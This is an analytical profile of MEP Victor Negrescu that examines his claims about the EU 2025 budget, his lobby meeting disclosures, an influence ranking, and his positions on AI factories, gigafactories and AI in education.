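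In October the Budgets Committee voted to reverse the Council's cuts and to ask for more than the Commission had proposed, according to the European Parliament's *EU budget 2025 to focus on research, health, education, and climate action*. The full Parliament did the same, and after three weeks of talks Parliament and the Council reached a deal on a Saturday morning in November. The two columns compare what MEPs asked for with what they got, using the agreed text in the European Parliament's *2025 budgetary procedure* (2024). Both show changes from the Commission's draft.

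| Programme | Parliament's request | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | +€242 million | +€25 million |
| Erasmus+ | +€70 million | no change |
| EU4Health | +€50 million | no change |
| Humanitarian aid | +€120 million | +€50 million |
| Border management | +€35 million | +€10 million |
| Civil protection | +€42 million | +€8 million |

Parliament approved the budget on 27 November by 418 votes to 185, with 67 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *2025 general budget* (2024). The budget allowed €199.4 billion in commitments and €155.2 billion in payments, the money the EU expected to pay out during the year.

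The best result for Negrescu's side was that the Council dropped its proposed cuts to research and student exchanges, although the Council often opens with cuts it does not expect to keep. Horizon Europe's budget still fell from €12.9 billion in 2024 to €12.8 billion, according to Science|Business' *Horizon Europe cuts avoided*.

On health, Negrescu had asked for an extra €110 million, of which €50 million was for EU4Health, the EU's health programme, and the rest for health research. He got €15 million, all of it for research:

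15 ÷ 110 ≈ 14%

Negrescu gives himself the most credit on education. In the S&D Group's *EU budget 2025*, an article under his name, he wrote that he had added €422 million for Erasmus+ on top of the Commission's proposal. But the European Parliament's *EU Budget 2025 deal* (2024) attributes this money to previous savings, and €360 million of it had become available earlier in 2024. That leaves €62 million, close to the €70 million he had asked for. It is unclear whether the negotiators won this money or it would have come anyway.

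His article also claims €30 million more for agriculture, especially young farmers. The agreed text contains no such increase and puts the main farm fund €201.1 million below the Commission's revised draft. This need not mean less money for farmers, since the fund has other income, but it does affect Parliament's headline figure. Parliament announced that it had won €230.7 million beyond the Commission's draft. That sum matches the increases in the agreed text but leaves out the reductions to the farm fund and to a cybersecurity centre:

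€230.7 million − €201.1 million − €5.0 million = €24.6 million

The net gain was therefore about €25 million, plus €20 million of recycled research money. Almost half of the €230.7 million (€104.5 million) went to 33 pilot projects and similar trial schemes. The Council can agree to temporary funding like this more easily than to a permanent increase.

Negrescu won less than he asked for, as a rapporteur negotiating a budget with 27 governments always will, but he protected the programmes he cared about in a year when interest costs had doubled. However, most of the budget growth he presented as an achievement was already in the Commission's draft.

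### Later budget files

The EU changes its budget several times a year through amending budgets. In July 2025 Parliament voted 534 to 102, with 56 abstentions, to approve one that entered the previous year's surplus of €1,345 million in the budget, according to the European Parliament's *Draft amending budget 1/2025* (2025). Such a surplus reduces member states' contributions. The general rapporteur for a year's budget normally also drafts Parliament's reports on its amending budgets, so Negrescu probably drafted the report on this one. He had also been shadow rapporteur for three amending budgets to the 2024 budget.

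He has since gone back to tabling amendments to budgets for which he is not rapporteur. In October 2026 his office announced that the rapporteurs for the 2027 budget had backed some of his amendments, on a Black Sea maritime security hub and on the EU's cybersecurity centre in Bucharest. The press release, carried by Agerpres as *Comunicat de presă* (2026), gives no amounts, and the Council still had to agree to Parliament's proposals.

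### His declared meetings

Parliament's rules require MEPs to publish their meetings with lobbyists and with representatives of foreign governments. Negrescu's disclosures are of particular interest because transparency is part of his portfolio. MP of the Week, an independent website that compiles Parliament's published data, counts 176 meetings with 156 organisations between August 2024 and June 2026, which puts him 116th among 718 MEPs. A high count can mean either that an MEP meets many lobbyists or that he reports his meetings carefully.

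At least 19 of the meetings concerned the 2025 budget, and about half of those were with EU bodies that depend on it. He met the European Public Prosecutor's Office twice and the police agency Europol once. The final budget gave them an extra €2 million and €5 million respectively. Such meetings are a normal part of budget-making, and they do not prove that he was the reason for the increases.

The list also shows that he heard from opposing sides. On taxing gambling, he twice met Rombet, a Romanian betting association, then consultants for a campaign for an online gambling levy to fund education, and later the European betting and lottery associations. Health companies and patient groups appear often, in keeping with his seat on the health committee. At least seven meetings dealt with AI. They included talks with music industry groups about copyright, a panel with PauseAI, which campaigns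 to halt the development of the most capable AI models, and a discussion of staffing at the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises those models.

According to the website, only 58% of Negrescu's meetings were with an organisation in the Transparency Register. This figure looks worse than it is, because embassies, ministers and EU agencies do not have to register. But some of the others not in the register are companies and trade associations, and his meetings with them are worth asking him about.

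The website also lists no related meeting for any of the 12 files on which he was shadow rapporteur. It states that a low figure may mean that no lobby meetings took place, and that it matches meetings to files only by procedure code. In February 2026, a month after he became shadow rapporteur for an opinion on the next Erasmus+ programme, Negrescu discussed Erasmus+ funding with the Coimbra Group, an association of universities. He declared the meeting, but the website did not count it because the entry has no code.

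### Fourth in an influence ranking

In July 2026 EU Matrix, a research firm that analyses EU politics, ranked Negrescu the fourth most influential MEP, behind European People's Party leader Manfred Weber, Metsola and S&D leader Iratxe García Pérez. Its *MEP Influence Index 2026* attributes his ranking to his institutional position and his direct work on the EU budget.

The formula explains much of this. Institutional factors, including leadership posts, rapporteurships, seniority and political network, make up 70% of the score. Contact with businesses and other interest groups counts for 15%, and voting for the remaining 15%. MEPs get a higher voting score for being on the winning side and close to the centre of their group, which favours loyal members of the large groups whether or not they persuaded anyone. Returning MEPs also receive three bonus points. The July version did not yet count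 each MEP's adopted amendments, which would measure influence over legislation more directly.

*Who Really Holds Political Influence in the European Parliament?*, an analysis by the Montenegrin Centre for Civic Education, describes it as unsurprising that holders of key leadership positions came out on top. Three other Vice-Presidents are also near the top, but most of the 14 are not, so Negrescu's title alone cannot account for his fourth place. His work on the budget very likely made the difference.

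EU Matrix calls its index indicative, concedes that its weights are partly subjective, and uses "influence" to mean power over outcomes, good or bad. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that Negrescu holds important posts but weak evidence of how well he has used them. EU Matrix expects the scores to shift when Parliament redistributes its posts in January 2027.

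## Public positions on AI, media and computing capacity, 2025 and 2026

Outside his budget work, Negrescu has used the vice-presidency to speak about AI at conferences, in press releases and in the Romanian media. These statements do not bind Parliament, but they show what he wants from AI policy. His office also claims some credit for Romania's first "AI factory".

### Algorithms and the news

In the second week of April 2025, the European Parliament hosted a conference called "European Media in an AI World" for journalists, media managers, AI experts and policymakers. Afterwards, Negrescu said that 42% of young Europeans get their information from social networks, and asked how much of that information was journalism. According to Mediafax's *Negrescu* (2025), he did not want a Europe in which algorithms decide what people know, believe or vote for.

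His stated goal was for citizens to have verified information, diverse sources and a free press, but he proposed no measure for reaching it. This is a little surprising, because he had a concrete idea in 2020, which was to let users of video platforms avoid the recommendation algorithm. EU law has since given users of the largest platforms something close to that, and he could at least have asked the Commission to enforce it.

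### Romania's missed deadlines

An AI factory is a computing centre built around a supercomputer suited to AI. The EU and participating countries buy these machines together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC JU (2025) describes each factory as a national one-stop shop where start-ups, smaller companies and researchers can get computing time, training, technical advice and help preparing their data.

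A gigafactory is a far larger centre for developing complex AI models, as Mares (2026), in *UE vrea șapte gigafabrici AI*, explains. The difference in cost gives an idea of the scale. The EU now plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*:

€30 billion ÷ 7 ≈ €4.3 billion each

The equipment for Romania's AI factory should cost a few tens of millions, or roughly a hundredth of that.

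On 30 May 2025 Negrescu spoke at the D-TECH Forum, a conference on digitisation and cybersecurity at the National Bank of Romania. Mirea (2025) reported in *Negrescu* that he complained Romania had missed two EU calls for AI factories. He said Bulgaria had decided to use money from its recovery plan to co-finance a gigafactory, and that Romania should consider doing the same. The EU planned five gigafactories at the time. He expected a final call for ordinary AI factories that summer and said he had convinced Romanian public institutions to apply.

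He was right about the main point. EuroHPC chose sites in seven countries in December 2024 and six more in March 2025, none of them in Romania. Bulgaria won a place in March with a project in Sofia that INSAIT's *Bulgaria will have its own AI factory* values at €90 million. Romania's National Institute for Research and Development in Informatics (ICI Bucharest) had joined a €198 million consortium led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's ICI joins EUR 1.5 bln European AI Infrastructure Initiative* (2024), but this did not bring a supercomputer to Bucharest.

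In the reported remarks, Negrescu did not say whose fault this was. Both selections took place while Marcel Ciolacu, then leader of Negrescu's party, was prime minister.

Negrescu gave his clearest defence of digital regulation in the same speech. Twelve days earlier, Romania had completed a rerun of its presidential election, after the Constitutional Court annulled the first vote, partly because voters had been manipulated online. Negrescu said recent events had shown how online tools can influence public opinion. He did not blame the public, and said people in positions of influence had to act first. He admitted that rules for technology are hard to write and meet resistance, but asked what would happen without them, for example if AI systems processed personal data without consent. As in April, he did not say which rules he wanted.

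### Skills and the next EU budget

At the Green Transition Forum in Sofia in June 2025, Negrescu said that Europe risks losing the race for competitiveness if it does not invest seriously in people, according to Duțescu (2025), in *Negrescu*. He said that without specialists and digital skills, the technological transition would remain a plan on paper. He asked how many people had any training in AI, and said that fewer than a third of Romanians and Bulgarians had basic digital skills. Eurostat's figures for 2023 were 28% in Romania and 36% in Bulgaria, so his estimate was correct for Romania but slightly too low for Bulgaria.

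Negrescu proposed an "Erasmus 2.0" open to young people without higher education and to less developed regions, and a regional initiative for education and innovation in Central and Eastern Europe. He also wanted 20% of the EU's next long-term budget to go to education and training, twice the share he had sought from the pandemic recovery fund.

The 20% was very ambitious. A month later the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, which would make his share:

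0.20 × €2 trillion ≈ €400 billion

The Commission proposed about €41 billion for Erasmus+. Other EU funds also pay for training, so the gap is smaller than the difference between these two numbers, but it is still very large. The figure makes most sense as a starting point for negotiation.

Negrescu supported his case with his record on the 2025 budget. He repeated his claim to have secured an extra €422 million for Erasmus+, most of which came from earlier savings. He also mentioned €90 million of pilot projects in education, health, digitalisation and entrepreneurship. The €90 million figure is plausible, since the final budget contained €104.5 million for pilot projects and similar schemes in all fields.

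### Who won the AI factory?

On 10 October 2025, EuroHPC announced six more AI factories, this time including one in Romania. On 21 August 2026, the Romanian news site DCNews credited Negrescu, in the headline of *Apare prima fabrică AI în România*, with obtaining tens of millions of euros in European funding for the Romanian factory.

EuroHPC's announcement doesn't support that wording. Its Governing Board, on which the EU and the participating countries sit, approved the selection, and MEPs have no vote there. The announcement does not mention Negrescu. It names ICI Bucharest as the host and co-coordinator, together with the Politehnica university in Bucharest. The other six partners are:

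- the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca
- the National Institute of Research and Development for Biological Sciences
- the Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence
- the Transilvania IT Association
- the National Council of Small and Medium Sized Private Enterprises
- the Association of Romanian Digital Innovation Hubs

There is still good evidence that he helped. On 19 May 2025, six weeks before the deadline, ICI Bucharest hosted a meeting to explore a Romanian bid. Outsourcing Today's *Romania explores the opportunity to develop a national AI Factory* (2025) places the meeting in the context of an initiative by Negrescu, who attended. The participants were still discussing basics such as how the factory would operate, who would govern it and how Romania could share the cost. Four of the eight eventual partners took part: ICI, Politehnica, the small-business council and the Transilvania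 association. This fits his statement later that month that he had persuaded institutions to apply.

Adrian-Victor Vevera, ICI's director, gave a different account, tracing the project to at least four years of work in European supercomputing, including the Barcelona partnership (Romania Insider, *Romania’s first AI Factory could be operational in 2027*, 2026). The accounts are compatible, because an institute can have the expertise for a bid and still need a politician to bring the partners together. When the result came out, Negrescu himself attributed the success to cooperation between universities, researchers, industry and administration after several failed attempts (Romanian Business Journal, *Romania joins the EuroHPC*, 2025). By June 2026 his office was saying the factory had been "initiated" at the previous edition of Romanian Digital Day, an event he organises in Parliament.

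The amount is harder to check because EuroHPC's announcement didn't give one. According to *România deschide prima „fabrică” de inteligență artificială în 2027* (Gheorghe, 2026), Vevera estimated that the equipment would cost a few tens of millions of euros and said the Romanian state would have to pay for energy and staff. Romania Insider gives a total of more than €70 million, but for two Romanian AI factories together. "Tens of millions" is therefore a fair description of the machine's cost, but not an established figure for the EU's contribution. The money goes to the project rather than to anything Negrescu controls.

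Negrescu helped to start the bid. He seems to have noticed the deadline and pressed people in Romania to meet it, which is a useful role for an MEP in such a case.

The factory does not exist yet. In October 2025 EuroHPC expected to deploy the new sites in 2026. In May 2026 Vevera hoped it would open between March and May 2027. The project formally began on 1 September 2026, and Outsourcing Today's *RO AI Factory project started its implementation* gives the end of 2027 as its operating date, although Vevera still hoped it would be running by mid-2027. He expected the Commission to open an international tender for the equipment by the end of 2026. The full system could in theory perform more than five billion billion AI calculations per second, according to Romania Insider.

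Negrescu spoke about Romania's role in European AI at the partners' kick-off meeting on 5 October 2026, according to an ICI press release carried by Agerpres.

### The gigafactory dispute

By 2026 Negrescu was putting more emphasis on investment and the risk of falling behind, whereas a year earlier he had worried about chaos without rules. At Romanian Digital Day, he said Europe could no longer be only a consumer or "simple regulator" of technologies that others develop, according to a 9 June release from his office carried by Agerpres. He called for massive investment in AI, digital infrastructure, research and skills, and warned that Romania risked becoming economically irrelevant if it missed the AI revolution. In the same speech, he still listed regulation among the kinds of European support that Romania needs.

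The participants adopted recommendations for the next EU budget, including spending more on research, supporting European start-ups and narrowing digital gaps between member states.

The Romanian government wanted to build a "Black Sea AI Gigafactory" near the coast, where it expected electricity production to grow, mainly from nuclear power. In late June 2026 the finance ministry announced that companies from four continents had expressed interest. The ministry was still looking for a company strong and experienced enough to lead the consortium, according to Mediafax's *Black Sea A.I. Gigafactory a stârnit interesul mai multor companii* (2026).

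Five weeks later the EU opened its competition, now for seven gigafactories instead of five, which it aims to have running by mid-2028. Stan reported that the Commission wants a "sovereign" AI infrastructure as worry grows about Europe's digital dependence.

Romanian journalists disagreed about what this meant for their country. On 30 July, Mares described Romania as a bystander, while Dumitrescu (2026), in *UE lansează competiția pentru șapte gigafabrici de inteligență artificială*, wrote that it was entering the competition with a €4 billion project.

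On 3 August, Negrescu called the competition another major missed opportunity that could set Romania's development back by years, and he asked for explanations, according to DCNews' *România riscă să piardă o investiție strategică în inteligența artificială* (2026). The headline refers to Romania's "exclusion" from the programme. Later that month, he told the same site that the state had not taken the steps needed to obtain new EU funding for AI centres. It remains unclear whether the EU excluded Romania or Romania never applied.

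His complaint is still consistent with the one he made in May 2025. At that time, he could point institutions to another deadline and help them meet it. A gigafactory bid is harder to help with because it needs billions of euros and a company willing to lead it, and an MEP can supply neither.

### AI in schools

Negrescu gave his fullest recent account of AI in education at the 2026 policy debate of the Lifelong Learning Platform, an umbrella group of 45 European education networks. He closed the event, held at Parliament's premises in Brussels. *High Level Policy Debate on Artificial Intelligence at the European Parliament*, an account by EfVET, an association of vocational training providers, lists him as co-chair of Parliament's intergroup on education and skills.

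Negrescu argued that no European country can deal with AI in education on its own and that governments should develop common strategies. He said they should consult teachers, parents, students, businesses, researchers and civil society. He asked technology companies to work with educators to build AI systems specifically for education, instead of leaving schools to adapt general tools. He also wanted governments to provide dedicated funding for AI in education and for digital skills.

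Elisa Gambardella, the platform's president, had opened the debate by saying, "We cannot just accept, passively, the common assumption that AI is inevitable." She wanted educators to decide how much AI they wanted, if any, and warned that AI would increase inequality if pupils did not first acquire basic skills.

In his closing remarks, Negrescu said that the platform's members would not accept AI in education unquestioningly or let others exclude them from decisions about it. But his proposals concern how to introduce AI well, with better products and more money, and largely leave out whether a school should use it. Consultation could in principle lead to less use of AI, but a budget reserved for AI makes that outcome less likely.

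Three trials reported in 2026 suggest that Gambardella's question is worth answering. Their results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores normally vary.

| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor | maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy with an AI tutor | small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
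| A US university, 30 instructors | final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and the loss at the American university would lower an average student to about the 36th.

Google DeepMind estimated the gain at more than a year of typical progress in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Google makes the tutor, so there is reason for some caution. Teachers led the sessions, which supports Negrescu's view that educators should be closely involved. But the stronger students gained most, which is close to what Gambardella feared.

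The Tennessee result is more awkward for Negrescu, who wants companies to make products specifically for education. Khan Academy does so, yet Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* (2026) that students seldom used the AI tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same university course and found that those with access to an AI tutor did worse.

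The trials involved different ages, subjects and products, so they do not show whether AI tutors work in general. But they are a reason to make the funding Negrescu wants conditional on schools testing a system on their own pupils before governments pay for it everywhere.
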